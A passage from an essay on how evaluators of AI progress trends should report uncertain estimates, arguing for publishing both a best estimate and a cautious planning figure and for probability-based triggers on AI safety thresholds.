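This doesn't mean the evaluator should publish 3.8 months as its central estimate. The planner would take that figure as the middle of the distribution and add her own safety margin. If the evaluator had shifted the whole distribution to match, she would end up planning for 3.0 months, because both of them would have adjusted for the same risk. Other readers face different risks. A company deciding whether to build a data centre may lose more if progress is slower than expected, and it can't undo an adjustment that nobody told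 it about. An estimate adjusted for caution also tends to move back towards the truth as results come in, and if an evaluator's warnings keep shrinking, readers will be less likely to believe the next one.

The evaluator can publish two labelled figures, a best estimate of 5 months and a cautious planning case of 3.8 months. This addresses the objection that most readers will remember a single number, so the evaluator should choose it with the consequences in mind. AISI similarly separated its estimate from its advice. It kept its 4.7-month trend and declined to announce a faster one, but still told organisations that now was the time to invest in strong security.

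Safety thresholds should work this way too. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time progress reaches twice its old pace. If those measures apply only once the best estimate exceeds 2 times the old pace, everyone involved has a reason to argue about whether it is 1.9 or 2.1. The rule could instead require them once there is more than a 20% chance that progress has passed that threshold. That chance was 43% in the earlier rough calculations from METR's benchmark evidence, or 21% with a less favourable baseline, so the measures would apply in both cases.
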